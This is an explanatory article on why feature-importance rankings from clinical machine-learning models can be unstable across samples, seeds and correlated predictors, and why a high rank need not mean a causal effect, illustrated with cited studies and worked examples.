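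Smaller resamples are hard to use in a small cohort. In the Belgrade study, a resample of 35.5% of the patients would include about 19 heart-failure admissions, too few to fit a model with 16 predictors. A team in that position can still use the ordinary bootstrap, but its rank intervals are probably too short.

Resampling is more complicated for clinical variables than for schools' exam results, because each school provides a separate sample, while variables such as age and a blood test are measured in the same patients. Hall and Miller show that resampling whole patients can give misleading results for some rankings of many genes, and suggest resampling each gene separately. That may suit genes scored one at a time, but it would not suit a multivariable clinical model because it would destroy the correlations that the model has to adjust for.

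### Students in India and Japan

Differences between samples can easily look like differences between populations. In *Do machine learning models really encode cross-cultural lifestyle-health differences?*, Takaoka, Ruban and colleagues (2026) reanalysed their own comparison of students aged 18 to 25. Their preliminary analysis had suggested a "metabolic" pattern of risk in India and a "psychosocial" one in Japan. After exclusions, they had 482 students from one Indian university and 70 from one Japanese university.

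The first problem was the obesity model. They had defined obesity as a body mass index (BMI) of 25 or more and then included BMI among the predictors. In India, all three of their models separated obese from non-obese students perfectly. When they removed BMI, performance fell to chance. The table shows the AUC on held-out students for obesity and for the other outcome, stress:

| Outcome and cohort | Logistic regression | Random forest | Boosted trees |
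|---|---|---|---|
| Obesity, India, with BMI | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Obesity, India, without BMI | 0.568 | 0.526 | 0.503 |
| Stress, India | 0.667 | 0.666 | 0.707 |
| Stress, Japan | 0.571 | 0.571 | 0.490 |

When the random forest included BMI, BMI had an impurity importance of 0.91 and a permutation importance of 0.50, the difference between a perfect AUC and chance. Without BMI, the model could not predict obesity. The software still ranked the lifestyle predictors (diet, sleep and exercise) because it scales the impurity scores of the remaining predictors to add up to 1. Only two of the Japanese students were obese, too few for any useful comparison between the countries.

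Takaoka and colleagues also found that excluding students with chronic illnesses had removed every case of diabetes and hypertension, so they dropped both outcomes. That left stress, which they measured with a single question on a scale from 0 to 10 and counted as high at 5 or above. They had intended to use a validated ten-question scale, but the survey data included none of its questions.

In the preliminary analysis, which had no held-out students, sleep duration had an impurity importance of 0.47 for stress in Japan. This was the main evidence for the psychosocial pattern. When Takaoka and colleagues held out some students, the impurity importance of sleep was 0.22, and its permutation importance on the held-out students was −0.004. The permutation importance was 0.067 for BMI and 0.040 for exercise, so the researchers concluded that both contributed more than sleep.

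The permutation scores cast doubt on the claim about sleep, but they are too weak to support the same claim about BMI or exercise. The Japanese test set had 14 students. The reported AUCs correspond to seven with high stress and seven without, which makes 49 pairs of one student from each group, and each pair changes the AUC by about 0.02. BMI's score therefore amounts to about three pairs and exercise's to about two. The 95% confidence interval for the forest's AUC ran from 0.29 to 0.82, so the model may have predicted no better than chance.

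Takaoka and colleagues then tested whether the difference in cohort size could explain the difference in importance scores. They drew 70 students at random from the Indian cohort, refitted the random forest for stress and recorded the impurity scores. They did this 300 times and took the middle 95% of each predictor's scores. According to the abstract, every Japanese value fell within these ranges, but the results section reports one exception, a food-preference category whose importance was close to zero.

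That exception means little, because with nine scores there would be roughly a one-in-three chance of at least one falling outside its 95% range even if the two populations were identical. The ranges are also slightly too narrow, because the subsamples all came from the same 482 students. Wider ranges would make the Japanese values look even less unusual.

The test shows that 70 students are too few to reveal a difference between the countries, though Takaoka and colleagues acknowledge that one may exist. They add that the two groups were convenience samples with very different response patterns, so even a clear difference in importance might have come from recruitment instead of culture.

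### Blood pressure in the Framingham data

Larger cohorts can also give unstable rankings when the model is flexible. In *Bootstrapping-based regularisation for reducing individual prediction instability in clinical risk prediction models*, Matijevic and Yau (2026) trained neural networks on bootstrap samples of data from 4,434 people in the Framingham Heart Study, a long-running American study of heart disease. The networks predicted coronary heart disease from age, sex, systolic and diastolic blood pressure, cholesterol and body mass index.

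SHAP ranked the two blood pressures first and second in one network, lower in others, and last in some. A researcher who trained only one network could have reported blood pressure as either the most or the least important of the six.

Systolic and diastolic pressure usually rise and fall together, so variance inflation probably explains part of this. Neural networks also start from random weights, and Matijevic and Yau don't report keeping these fixed, so some of the changes may come from the starting weights rather than the choice of patients.

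To address this, they train a single network whose predictions stay close to those of the bootstrapped networks. In the Framingham data, this reduced the average gap between the network's predictions and the bootstrap median from 0.088 to 0.057, with no substantial change in AUC. They argue that one network is easier to interpret than an average of many networks that use the predictors differently.

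However, stable predictions don't guarantee a stable ranking, because networks that rely on different blood pressure measurements can give the same patient a similar risk. Matijevic and Yau found that the SHAP values of their stabilised network closely matched those of an ordinary network trained on the same data, but this does not show whether the stabilised network would rank the predictors the same way in a new sample.

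### Too few patients or too few predictors?

Many small-cohort models have a low AUC. Lee, Baruzzo and colleagues (2024) argue in *Validity of feature importance in low-performing machine learning for tabular biomedical data* that whether such a model's ranking can be trusted depends on why the AUC is low, although readers often take a low AUC itself as a reason for distrust. A model may perform poorly because it has too few patients to learn from, or because nobody measured the most important predictors.

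They tested this with three simulated datasets, each with 10,000 observations and 20 independent predictors whose true order of importance they knew. They weakened a random forest either by repeatedly cutting the number of observations roughly in half or by removing predictors, starting with the most important. After each step, they compared the ranking of the remaining predictors with the original one.

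Removing observations changed the ranking, especially once the AUC fell below about 0.8, whereas removing predictors left the order of the others almost unchanged, even at an AUC between 0.6 and 0.7. In one simulation, a forest trained on ten observations had an AUC of 0.68, but its importance scores barely separated neighbouring predictors. A forest trained on all the observations but only ten predictors had a lower AUC, 0.62, yet its scores still clearly separated most neighbours.

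Lee and colleagues explain this by counting informative cases, which are patients in whom two predictors differ and the difference decides the outcome. A model needs such patients to rank the two predictors. A smaller sample contains fewer of them, whereas removing a third predictor leaves their number about the same. Correlated predictors rarely differ, so they are also hard to rank.

The evidence from real data is much weaker. Removing predictors preserved the ranking better than removing patients did in three of six medical datasets, and worse in the other three. Only two of these differences were statistically significant, one in each direction. When Lee and colleagues removed correlated predictors beforehand, the results moved closer to those from the simulations in most comparisons.

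One of the six was the Faisalabad heart-failure cohort, where removing predictors did slightly less harm, but the difference was not significant. The true order was unknown, so the ranking from all 299 patients served as the standard. If chance had put a predictor in the wrong place in that ranking, the comparison would have counted that place as correct.

Their results suggest that a model with an AUC of 0.65 may rank predictors reliably if it was fitted to 50,000 patients, but probably not if it was fitted to 200. They propose checking this by refitting the model on progressively smaller parts of the cohort. If performance hardly changes after small cuts, a shortage of predictors is the more likely cause of the low AUC. If it drops immediately, the model needs more patients. Even when the AUC is steady, predictors with nearly equal importance can swap ranks, because two correlated predictors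 can change places with almost no effect on accuracy.

Small samples also narrow the gap in scores between important and unimportant predictors. Lee and colleagues found this in both simulations and real datasets as they removed patients. Two cohorts of very different sizes, such as the Indian and Japanese students, could therefore have systematically different importance scores even if they came from the same population.

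### Patients used for training and patients used for SHAP

A SHAP ranking involves two sample sizes, the number of patients used to train the model and the number whose predictions researchers explain and average. Explaining predictions for more patients describes the fitted model more precisely, but it doesn't show how the ranking would change if the model were trained on different patients.

Kim and colleagues tested the second number on seven non-clinical datasets, on subjects such as bicycle hire, house prices and concrete strength. They trained a random forest on each dataset and ranked the predictors by mean absolute SHAP over 50, 100 or 300 rows. They then compared each ranking with one from up to 600 rows, and repeated the test over 20 random splits of the data.

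Fifty rows gave nearly the same ranking as the larger sample. The average rank correlation between the two was between 0.96 and 1.00, and the top five predictors overlapped by at least 92% on average. But both rankings in each comparison came from the same forest, so we can't tell from this how many patients are needed to train a model with a stable ranking.

In the two-predictor example with a correlation of 0.9, if the model's coefficients stay at 0.5 and 0.4, averaging the marginal SHAP values of 50 patients puts the predictors in the wrong order in fewer than 1% of samples. Refitting the model to a new sample of 100 patients reverses them 41% of the time.

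Fifty patients may still be too few for rare factors. Even 1,000 may have been too few for goserelin in the Dutch records. Most small clinical studies can avoid this problem by calculating SHAP values for the whole cohort, which is quick with a few hundred patients.

The same distinction matters for the bootstrap. Kim and colleagues also measured the stability of a table of coefficients that summarises the forest's predictions. They resampled the explained rows 50 times but kept the same forest. A clinical team that resampled only the explained patients would get narrow rank intervals, because every resample would describe the same model. To include the uncertainty from training, the team has to refit the model in each resample and repeat any tuning or predictor selection.

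## Why do correlated predictors swap places when the model is refitted?

A ranking can change even when the model is refitted to the same patients, because many fitting methods make random choices, such as which patients and predictors each tree may use. These choices depend on the seed, the number that starts the software's random number generator. Two seeds can produce models that predict equally well but rank the predictors differently. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a separate source of error from the limited number of patients.

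Changing the random seed can alter importance scores as much as changing the sample. In *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) simulated seven datasets with groups of predictors correlated at 0.9, and fitted tuned boosted-tree models to each with seven seeds. The seed accounted for 41% of the variation in SHAP importance and the dataset for 38%. Each dataset had 5,000 observations, so the sample would probably matter more in a small cohort.

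### How boosting, the lasso and forests divide the credit

Suppose markers A and B have a correlation of 0.9 and contribute equally to a numeric outcome, 0.5A + 0.5B + noise. At each step, a simplified version of boosting adds the marker that has the larger covariance with the residual, the part of the outcome that the model has not yet explained.

1. Both markers start with a covariance of 0.95 with the outcome, so chance decides which goes first. Suppose it is A.
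2. The model gives A a coefficient of 0.95. Since A carries most of the information in B, this leaves B with a covariance of only 0.095 with the residual.
3. The model gives B a coefficient of 0.095, a tenth of A's.

If fitting stops here, A has ten times the SHAP importance of B. Starting with B would give a model with the same error and the opposite ranking.

In practice, boosting uses smaller steps. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step gives A a coefficient of 0.095 instead of 0.95. A's covariance with the residual falls to 0.855 and B's to 0.865, so the next step updates B. Later steps roughly alternate between the two markers, which end up with similar coefficients.

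Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that going first gives a predictor no lasting advantage in this linear version. They attribute the advantage in real boosted trees to splitting at thresholds, to the effect of a tree's first split on later ones, and to the random subset of predictors available to each tree. In their simulations with groups of five equally important predictors, one predictor's share of its group's importance grew as they added trees to a single boosted model, but stayed flat when they averaged separately trained models with the same total number of trees. This supports the idea that fitting trees in sequence concentrates credit, although the three-step example exaggerates how it happens.

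The lasso makes no random choices, so refitting it with the same patients and the same penalty normally returns the same coefficients. The random seed matters only if the analyst chooses the penalty by cross-validation, because the software assigns patients to folds at random and different folds can lead to a different penalty. In the earlier example with markers A, B and C, a penalty of 0.2 left B with a coefficient of zero, while a penalty of 0.1 would give A a coefficient of 0.35 and B a coefficient of 0.05.

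Random forests spread the credit between A and B because each tree grows independently. Suppose each of 500 trees uses either A or B, with equal probability. In 95% of forests, between about 228 and 272 trees would use A, so neither marker would get more than about 1.2 times the credit of the other. With 5,000 trees, the limit would be about 1.06 times. If the markers were exactly tied, their order would still depend on the random seed. In a real cohort, one usually predicts slightly better, and a large forest can consistently rank it higher.

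Caraker and colleagues compared the methods on the Wisconsin breast-cancer data, which contain 30 measurements of cell nuclei for each of 569 tumour samples. Twenty-one pairs of measurements have correlations above 0.9. Over 50 refits to the same training data, the average rank correlation between SHAP rankings was 0.38 for boosted trees and 0.92 for random forests. Some of the disagreement between the boosted-tree rankings may come from the model settings rather than the random seed, because each refit also chose the best of 30 combinations of settings, and that choice could differ between refits.

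### Random forests repeated on unchanged data

In *An experimental study of the intrinsic stability of random forest variable importance*, Wang, Yang and Luo (2016) fitted a random forest ten times to each of 19 datasets without changing the data. Each forest had 20,000 trees, far more than the usual default of 500. They compared two rankings by dividing the number of predictors in both top-k lists by the number in either, then averaging the result over all values of k up to about 100.

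For permutation importance, this overlap was at least 0.96 in the eight datasets with 60 or fewer predictors, and between 0.74 and 0.91 in ten biological datasets with thousands of predictors and 50 to 203 samples. Adding trees made the rankings more repeatable, but they were not all identical even with 50,000 trees. Changing the seed altered the rankings less than leaving out a different tenth of the data did.

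Wang and colleagues also report rank correlations close to zero for the biological datasets. These are hard to reconcile with the overlaps, because two lists that share most of their predictors at every length must be in a similar order. The correlations may have been calculated incorrectly.

A clinical cohort with 300 patients and 15 predictors is more like the smaller datasets. A forest with enough trees should rank its predictors almost the same way every time, but that ranking can still be biased, as impurity rankings often are.

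### The set of equally good models

The seed reveals only some of the models that fit the data well. The Rashomon set contains every model of a chosen type whose error is within a tolerance ε of a reference model's error:

R(ε) = {f : error of f ≤ error of the reference model + ε}.

The name comes from the 1950 film *Rashomon*, in which four witnesses describe the same event differently. The reference is often the best model, but it could also be a risk score that a hospital already uses.

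The table shows how varied this set can be. It compares four models of the earlier relationship, Y = 0.5X₁ + 0.4X₂ + noise, where X₁ and X₂ have a correlation of 0.9. Each model divides the weight between the two predictors differently. A model reliance of 1 means that the model does not rely on that predictor.

| Coefficient of X₁ | Coefficient of X₂ | Squared error | Reliance on X₁ | Reliance on X₂ |
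|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.000 | 1.50 | 1.32 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.002 | 1.33 | 1.49 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 1.032 | 2.50 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0.9 | 1.050 | 1.00 | 2.46 |

The second model reverses the order, and its squared error is 0.002 higher. With 300 held-out patients, the estimated difference in error would have a standard error of about 0.005, so the team could not tell which model was better.

*All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* defines model class reliance as the lowest and highest reliance on a predictor among all the models in the Rashomon set:

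[lowest reliance in R(ε), highest reliance in R(ε)].

With a tolerance of 0.05, the range for X₁ extends from 1.0 or lower to at least 2.5. It would be only 1.26 to 1.69 if the predictors were uncorrelated. Every good model of that type relies on the predictor if the bottom of the range is well above 1, and none relies on it much if the top is close to 1. When the range is wide, a predictor's score in one model is a poor guide to its score in the others.

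The range depends on the tolerance and the type of model, both of which the analyst chooses. It gives only the extremes, so it cannot show whether most good models rely on a predictor or only a few do. Calculating it for complex models such as neural networks is still an open problem.

The best-fitting model may rank predictors differently from other models that fit well. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) compared importance rankings from the best small decision tree with rankings from the best 10,000. Kendall's tau reached 0.7 on only five datasets and was as low as 0.02 on one.

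### Adding resampling to the set of good models

The Rashomon set itself depends on the sample. Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023), in *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, took 500 bootstrap samples from a simulated dataset of 124 observations. The number of decision trees in the set ranged from ten to over ten thousand. In one sample, the importance of a predictor ranged from −0.1 to 0.33 across the good models, which suggests that a good model could do without it. In another it ranged from 0.33 to 0.36, which suggests that every good model needs it. (Zero means no importance on this scale.)

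They therefore combine the two sources of variation:

1. Draw many bootstrap samples of the patients.
2. Find the Rashomon set for each sample.
3. Calculate the predictor's importance in every model in the set.
4. For each possible score k, find the share of models in the set with an importance of k or less.
5. Average these shares over the bootstrap samples.

The result is a distribution of importance scores for each predictor, from which an analyst can take a median or an interval. Each sample counts equally, however many good models it has. Suppose one sample has 10 good models, of which 8 give a predictor an importance of 0.1 or less, and another has 1,000, of which 200 do. The average proportion is (0.8 + 0.2)/2 = 0.5.

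This describes the uncertainty much better than one model's score does, but it is practical only for simple models, such as small decision trees and linear models, where software can list or measure the Rashomon set. It also assumes that models with nearly the right error have nearly the right importance scores. The table above shows that this assumption can fail badly when predictors are correlated, unless the tolerance is very small.

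### Why no ranking can satisfy everyone

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that with collinear (highly correlated) predictors, no ranking can have all three of these properties:

- Faithful: if a model gives A a higher importance score than B, the ranking puts A above B.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every refitted model.
- Complete: the ranking puts one predictor above the other in every pair, with no ties.

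The proof requires only two acceptable models that disagree about a pair of predictors. Suppose the first model gives A the higher score and the second gives B the higher score. A complete ranking must place one above the other, so suppose it places A above B. A stable ranking must keep that order for the second model, but a faithful ranking must place B above A for that model, which is a contradiction. Placing B above A leads to the same contradiction with the first model.

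The ranking in the usual SHAP chart of a single model is unstable when the model is refitted. A ranking that allows ties is incomplete because it doesn't order every pair of predictors, and one based on SHAP values averaged over many refits is no longer faithful to each model.

Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The proof's practical importance depends on whether acceptable models rank the predictors differently, and correlation alone does not guarantee that they will. In data on 32,581 loans, applicants' age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age was about three times as important and the order never changed. The refits also need a source of variation. When Caraker and colleagues turned off the random sampling of rows and columns in XGBoost, all 50 seeds gave the same ranking.

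### How unequal are the scores within one boosted model?

A second result in *The Attribution Impossibility* gives the ratio between the importance of the predictor that a boosted model splits on first and that of a correlated partner:

ratio = 1/(1 − ρ²),

where ρ is their correlation. Once the model has used A, the part of B that A cannot explain has a variance of 1 − ρ². The derivation assumes that the model splits on A and B in the proportion 1 to (1 − ρ²), and that every split adds the same amount of importance. At a correlation of 0.9, a model with 100 splits would use A 84 times and B 16 times, a ratio of 5.3.

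Lean verified that the ratio follows from these assumptions, but it cannot check whether real trees satisfy them. Caraker and colleagues counted the splits in boosted models fitted to 2,000 simulated observations:

| Correlation | Formula | One split per tree | Trees 3 levels deep | Trees 6 levels deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.32 | 1.26 | 1.67 |
| 0.7 | 1.96 | 1.42 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
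| 0.9 | 5.26 | 1.99 | 1.30 | 1.90 |
| 0.95 | 10.26 | 2.16 | 1.32 | 2.03 |

The formula greatly overstates the imbalance at high correlations. The standard deviation of the importance per split was about 35% of the mean for single-split trees and 66% for trees six levels deep. The paper describes the ratio as an order-of-magnitude prediction and fits a weaker version to the single-split results.

They also derive an infinite ratio for the lasso by assuming that it keeps exactly one predictor from each correlated group. This assumption is too strong, since the lasso kept both A and B in the earlier example with a penalty of 0.1. The impossibility proof is unaffected because it uses none of these assumptions.

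### How often do the orders reverse?

Caraker and colleagues fitted 50 XGBoost models to the Wisconsin breast-cancer data and measured how often each pair of features swapped places in the SHAP ranking. In these data, "worst" refers to the largest nuclei in a sample.

| Pair | Correlation | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Worst perimeter and worst area | 0.98 | 48% |
| Mean concavity and mean concave points | 0.96 | 42% |
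| Worst radius and worst perimeter | 0.99 | 36% |
| Mean radius and mean perimeter | 0.99 | 28% |

How often a pair reverses also depends on how close its two importance scores are, so the most correlated pairs did not reverse most often. Worst perimeter and worst area had average scores of 0.940 and 0.901.

These rates reflect both the seed and the split into training and test data, since both differed for each model. Of the 435 pairs, 162 (37%) had a reversal rate above 10%. When the team kept the split fixed and changed only the seed, the number fell to 102 (23%).

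They then surveyed 77 public datasets, fitting 20 XGBoost models with different seeds to each. They called a dataset unstable if at least one pair of predictors with a correlation above 0.5 appeared in its less common order in more than 10% of the models. Fifty-two datasets (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 predictors and 93% among the rest. Six of the nine datasets they classed as health-related were unstable, although one of the nine is about software defects.

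Caraker and colleagues call 68% a conservative estimate because an unstable pair is easy to miss with only 20 models. If the less common order truly occurs 10% of the time, the survey has only a 32% chance of flagging the pair. At 15%, the chance is 60%.

However, counting a dataset as unstable because of a single pair pushes the estimate up. A pair with a true swap rate of 5% still has a 7.5% chance of being flagged. If a dataset had ten such pairs and they were independent, the chance of flagging at least one would be 54%. The true share could therefore be higher or lower than 68%. The survey also counts a swap between 30th and 31st place the same as a swap at the top, so it does not show how often refitting changes a study's main conclusion.

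### Do swaps between near-duplicates matter?

These reversals may be harmless when the correlated predictors measure the same property. Perimeter and area both measure the size of a nucleus, so a reader learns that size matters whichever ranks first, and *The Attribution Impossibility* recommends describing such predictors as interchangeable. A reversal can mislead when only one of the two predictors affects the outcome. In a simulated example from *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026), good models used predictor 599 in place of predictor 600, the correlated neighbour that actually affected the outcome. The two had similar importance scores, and the models predicted well with either.

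A swap matters little when the predictors measure the same thing and the reader knows it. It can mislead when a study reports only its top five predictors, because one near-duplicate may make the list while the other doesn't. A reader could then conclude that perimeter matters and area does not.

Shifting weight between two correlated predictors can also change the rank of an unrelated one. Suppose the example with X₁ and X₂ also includes an independent predictor, X₃, with a coefficient of 0.6. X₃ ranks first in the model with coefficients of 0.5 for X₁ and 0.4 for X₂, but second in the model where X₁ has the full 0.9. The second model's error is only 3% higher.

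Many correlated predictors overlap only partly. Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications with five types of income, such as salary and bonus, correlated at 0.7. They fitted 25 models and used SHAP to find the main reason for each rejection. For 43% of the 6,602 rejected applicants, the main reason depended on which model they used. A clinic that told patients their most important risk factor could face the same problem. At a correlation of 0.7, one predictor explains only about half the variance of the other, so treating the first would not necessarily address the second.

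## Does a high rank mean that a factor causes the disease?

A ranking can stay the same in every sample and every refitted model and still mislead about causes. Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Explainable AI in Healthcare* using simulated patients, because in a simulation the researchers decide what causes the disease.

In their simulation, high blood pressure, older age and diabetes each raised the risk of kidney disease directly. Smoking raised it only by raising blood pressure, and insulin had no effect on it. Carriero and colleagues kept only hospital patients, left diabetes out of the data, and fitted boosted trees to 20,000 patients with the other four predictors. In 100,000 new patients, the model had an AUC of 0.80 and its predicted risks were close to the observed ones. These are the SHAP results:

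| Predictor | True effect on kidney disease | SHAP result |
|---|---|---|
| Insulin prescription | None | Ranked first, raises the predicted risk |
| High blood pressure | Raises the risk | Ranked far above smoking |
| Age | Raises the risk | Older age lowers the predicted risk |
| Smoking | Raises the risk through blood pressure | Ranked last |

Some misleading predictors are easy to spot, such as follow-up time in a model of death or body mass index in a model of obesity, but the four predictors here would look reasonable in any clinical paper. Chance is also unlikely to explain the results, given so many patients.

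### Why smoking ranked last

High blood pressure is a mediator in this simulation, meaning it lies on the causal path from another factor, smoking, to the outcome. Once the model includes high blood pressure, adding smoking improves its predictions only slightly.

Suppose 40% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers have high blood pressure, and people's risk of kidney disease is 15% with high blood pressure and 5% without it, whether or not they smoke. The overall risk is then 9% for smokers and 7% for non-smokers. A correct model with both predictors would not use smoking, because it adds no information once blood pressure is known, but preventing people from smoking would still prevent some kidney disease.

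### Why age looked protective

A collider is a variable that two other variables both affect. Here, age and kidney disease both make hospital admission more likely, so admission is a collider. Studying only admitted patients can create an association between its two causes, or reverse one that already exists. This is called collider bias. Here is an invented population of 1,000 younger and 1,000 older people:

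| | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|
| Have kidney disease | 50 (5%) | 100 (10%) |
| Admitted, with kidney disease | 20 | 50 |
| Admitted, without kidney disease | 19 | 180 |
| Share of admitted patients with kidney disease | 51% | 22% |

Older people have twice the risk in the population but less than half the risk among admitted patients. This happens because older people go to hospital for reasons other than the disease far more often than younger people do.

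Older patients in the hospital did have less kidney disease, and this pattern would help the model predict the disease in similar hospitals. Carriero and colleagues therefore warn against treating an unexpected direction as a sign that a model is faulty. But the pattern is not reliable evidence of how ageing affects the kidneys. Many small cohorts include only hospital patients, so their rankings are open to the same bias.

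### Why insulin ranked first

A confounder causes both a factor and the outcome. Diabetes causes kidney disease and leads doctors to prescribe insulin. Because the data did not include diabetes, the model used insulin as a substitute for it. If the researchers had recorded diabetes, insulin would probably have lost most of its importance. A doctor who stopped prescribing insulin because of the ranking would harm patients without protecting their kidneys.

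Real data can produce similar results. In *Web-based Machine Learning Model for Predicting Chronic Kidney Disease*, a study of people with type 2 diabetes, use of rapid-acting insulin raised the predicted risk of kidney disease and older age lowered it. More severe or longer-lasting diabetes could explain the insulin result, though the diagnosis itself cannot, since all the patients had it. Chronic heart disease and dental pulp problems also appeared protective. The study suggests this may be because these patients seek care more often or because the insurance claims lack some confounders.

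### The Table 2 fallacy

Epidemiologists identified a similar problem in regression models. In many medical articles, Table 1 describes the patients and Table 2 lists an adjusted odds ratio for every variable in the model. The Table 2 fallacy is to read all of these ratios as the same kind of causal effect.

Westreich and Greenland (2013), in *The Table 2 Fallacy*, explain it with a study of whether HIV infection raises the ten-year risk of stroke. They assume that age and smoking affect both HIV infection and stroke, so the model adjusts for both:

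log odds of stroke = b₀ + b₁ × HIV + b₂ × smoking + b₃ × age.

If there are no other confounders, b₁ is the total effect of HIV, meaning its effect through every causal path. b₂ is only a direct effect of smoking, because it leaves out any strokes that smoking causes by making HIV infection more likely. b₃ also leaves out any effect of age through smoking and HIV.

Now suppose that an unmeasured factor, U, affects both smoking and stroke. The estimate for HIV is still valid, because U is linked to HIV only through smoking, and the model adjusts for smoking. But the smoking coefficient, b₂, mixes the effect of smoking with the effect of U. The age coefficient is biased too, because age and U both affect smoking, which makes smoking a collider. Among people who smoke the same amount, age and U can be associated even if they are unrelated in the population.

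Ranking these three coefficients would therefore compare a total effect with two numbers that are not causal effects. Even without U, it would compare a total effect with two partial ones. To estimate the total effects, Westreich and Greenland suggest a model with all three variables for HIV, one with smoking and age for smoking, and one with age alone for age. *The Table 2 Fallacy*, a teaching page on DAGitty, a website for drawing causal diagrams, concludes that usually at most one coefficient in a model is a total causal effect.

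The mistake also occurs in larger studies. In *Comment on Williamson et al. (OpenSAFELY)*, Westreich, Edwards and Van Smeden (2021) raised the same concern about a prominent study of risk factors for death from COVID-19.

### Would coefficients be safer than SHAP?

Replacing SHAP values with regression coefficients would not solve these problems. In a linear model, marginal SHAP values are calculated directly from the coefficients, so both have the same causal limitations.

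Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give an example in which even the correct model is misleading. A patient eats breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes, although the doctor said not to. The measured glucose is

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrate + 40 × diabetes + noise,

where diabetes is 1 for the 15% of patients who have it and 0 for the rest. Carbohydrate intake at breakfast is unrelated to diabetes. With the averages and spreads they chose, the exact model for diabetes is a logistic regression:

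log odds of diabetes = 0.4 × glucose − 0.16 × carbohydrate − 43.7.

Carbohydrate has a negative coefficient because a high-carbohydrate breakfast can also explain a high glucose reading. For a reading of 135, the probability of diabetes is 66% if the carbohydrate intake was 60, but only 7% if it was 80. Knowing the intake helps the doctor interpret the test, but eating more carbohydrate does not protect against diabetes.

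Glucose is a collider here because both breakfast and diabetes affect it. The bias came from including a consequence of the disease among the predictors, not from selecting patients as in the kidney example. Martin and Haufe found the same effect in a second simulation, where a high body mass index raised the risk of diabetes but had negative SHAP values once the model included two measures of blood sugar.

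Ranking predictors one at a time would give carbohydrate a score of zero and restore some of smoking's importance in the kidney example. But it would still rank insulin highly, because diabetes confounds the association whether or not other predictors are in the model. It would not correct the result for age either, because the data come only from hospital patients.

### Description or a source of hypotheses?

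*In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models in healthcare* (Carriero and colleagues, 2025) argues that explanation methods such as SHAP only describe patterns in the data used to build a model, as do simple models whose workings anyone can read. It also argues that readers find it hard not to interpret explanations causally. They may trust a model because its explanation confirms what they already believe, or reject a good model because its explanation conflicts with clinical knowledge. Carriero and colleagues would instead base trust on validation in new patients and on studies of whether using the model improves decisions.

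A purely descriptive ranking can be made without a causal diagram. The model behind it must still predict well in new patients, which is hard to achieve with a small cohort.

Other researchers treat rankings as a source of hypotheses. *Construction of an interpretable prediction model for poor functional outcome*, a study of patients with bleeding in the brain, describes its SHAP results as "hypothesis-generating rather than confirmatory". *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, a study of fertility treatment, warns that a high SHAP value for embryo quality or a woman's age is not evidence that changing that factor would change the chance of a live birth.

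A ranking can be a poor guide even to which hypotheses to test first. In the kidney simulation, researchers who started at the top would have tested insulin first and smoking last. In a small cohort, the top factor may also rank first by chance. Researchers would need to consider how each factor could affect the disease before choosing one, and then test it in different patients.

An article in the SHAP software's own documentation shows how researchers might test a factor without an experiment. Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, simulated 10,000 customers deciding whether to renew a subscription. Advertising had no effect on renewal, yet it ranked among the top three predictors because it was correlated with things that did. They then used double machine learning, which works as follows:

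1. Predict the factor of interest, here advertising, from its possible confounders.
2. Predict the outcome from the same confounders.
3. Test whether the part of the factor left unexplained in step 1 predicts the part of the outcome left unexplained in step 2.

This method gave no evidence that advertising affected renewal (p = 0.85). It works only if the researchers have measured the confounders, so it could not have corrected the insulin result without data on diabetes. It also requires two good prediction models, which may be hard to fit with a few dozen events.

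### Shapley values that use a causal diagram

A third approach builds causal knowledge into the importance measure. It requires a causal diagram, in which arrows show which variables affect which others.

*Causal Shapley Values* replaces the conditional averages in SHAP with averages under an intervention:

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)].

Here f is the model, and "do" means setting the predictors in S to the patient's values rather than just observing them. Setting a predictor changes the variables it affects but not those that affect it.

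Suppose a model uses only blood pressure and adds 0.1 to the log odds per unit. Smokers' blood pressure is 5 units above the cohort average, and one smoker's is 8 units above it. The patient's prediction is therefore 0.8 above average. The formulas in *Causal Shapley Values* divide it as follows:

| Method and assumption | Smoking | Blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP | 0 | 0.80 |
| Conditional SHAP | 0.25 | 0.55 |
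| Causal, smoking raises blood pressure | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Causal, a shared cause explains the correlation | 0 | 0.80 |
| Asymmetric causal, smoking raises blood pressure | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The two symmetric causal rows use the same model and data and differ only in the diagram, so a wrong diagram gives a wrong answer that may not be detectable from the data. The asymmetric version considers only orders in which causes come before their effects, which gives smoking all the credit for its indirect effect. This version can be sensitive to the diagram. In one example, two predictors' shares changed from 0.25 each to 0 and 0.5 after the analyst added an arrow between them, although neither affected the other.

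*Causal Shapley Values* does not require a complete diagram. The analyst can put the predictors into ordered groups, for example age and sex, then habits, then blood tests. For each group, the analyst also has to say whether its members are correlated because they affect each other or because they share a cause.

Even with a correct diagram, these values describe effects on the model's prediction, which may differ from effects on the disease. Carriero and colleagues' model uses insulin, so setting insulin to "yes" raises the predicted risk, and these values still assign importance to insulin. Martin and Haufe found that causal Shapley values made carbohydrate look protective in the breakfast example for the same reason.

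The cc-Shapley measure replaces the model's prediction with the actual outcome. It uses the observed value of the predictor of interest but sets the others by intervention, which prevents collider bias. Carbohydrate then scores zero. But a high score still does not prove a causal effect. Glucose scores highly even though it is a consequence of diabetes in this example, and insulin would still score above zero because it is associated with kidney disease on its own. The method also assumes no unmeasured confounders.

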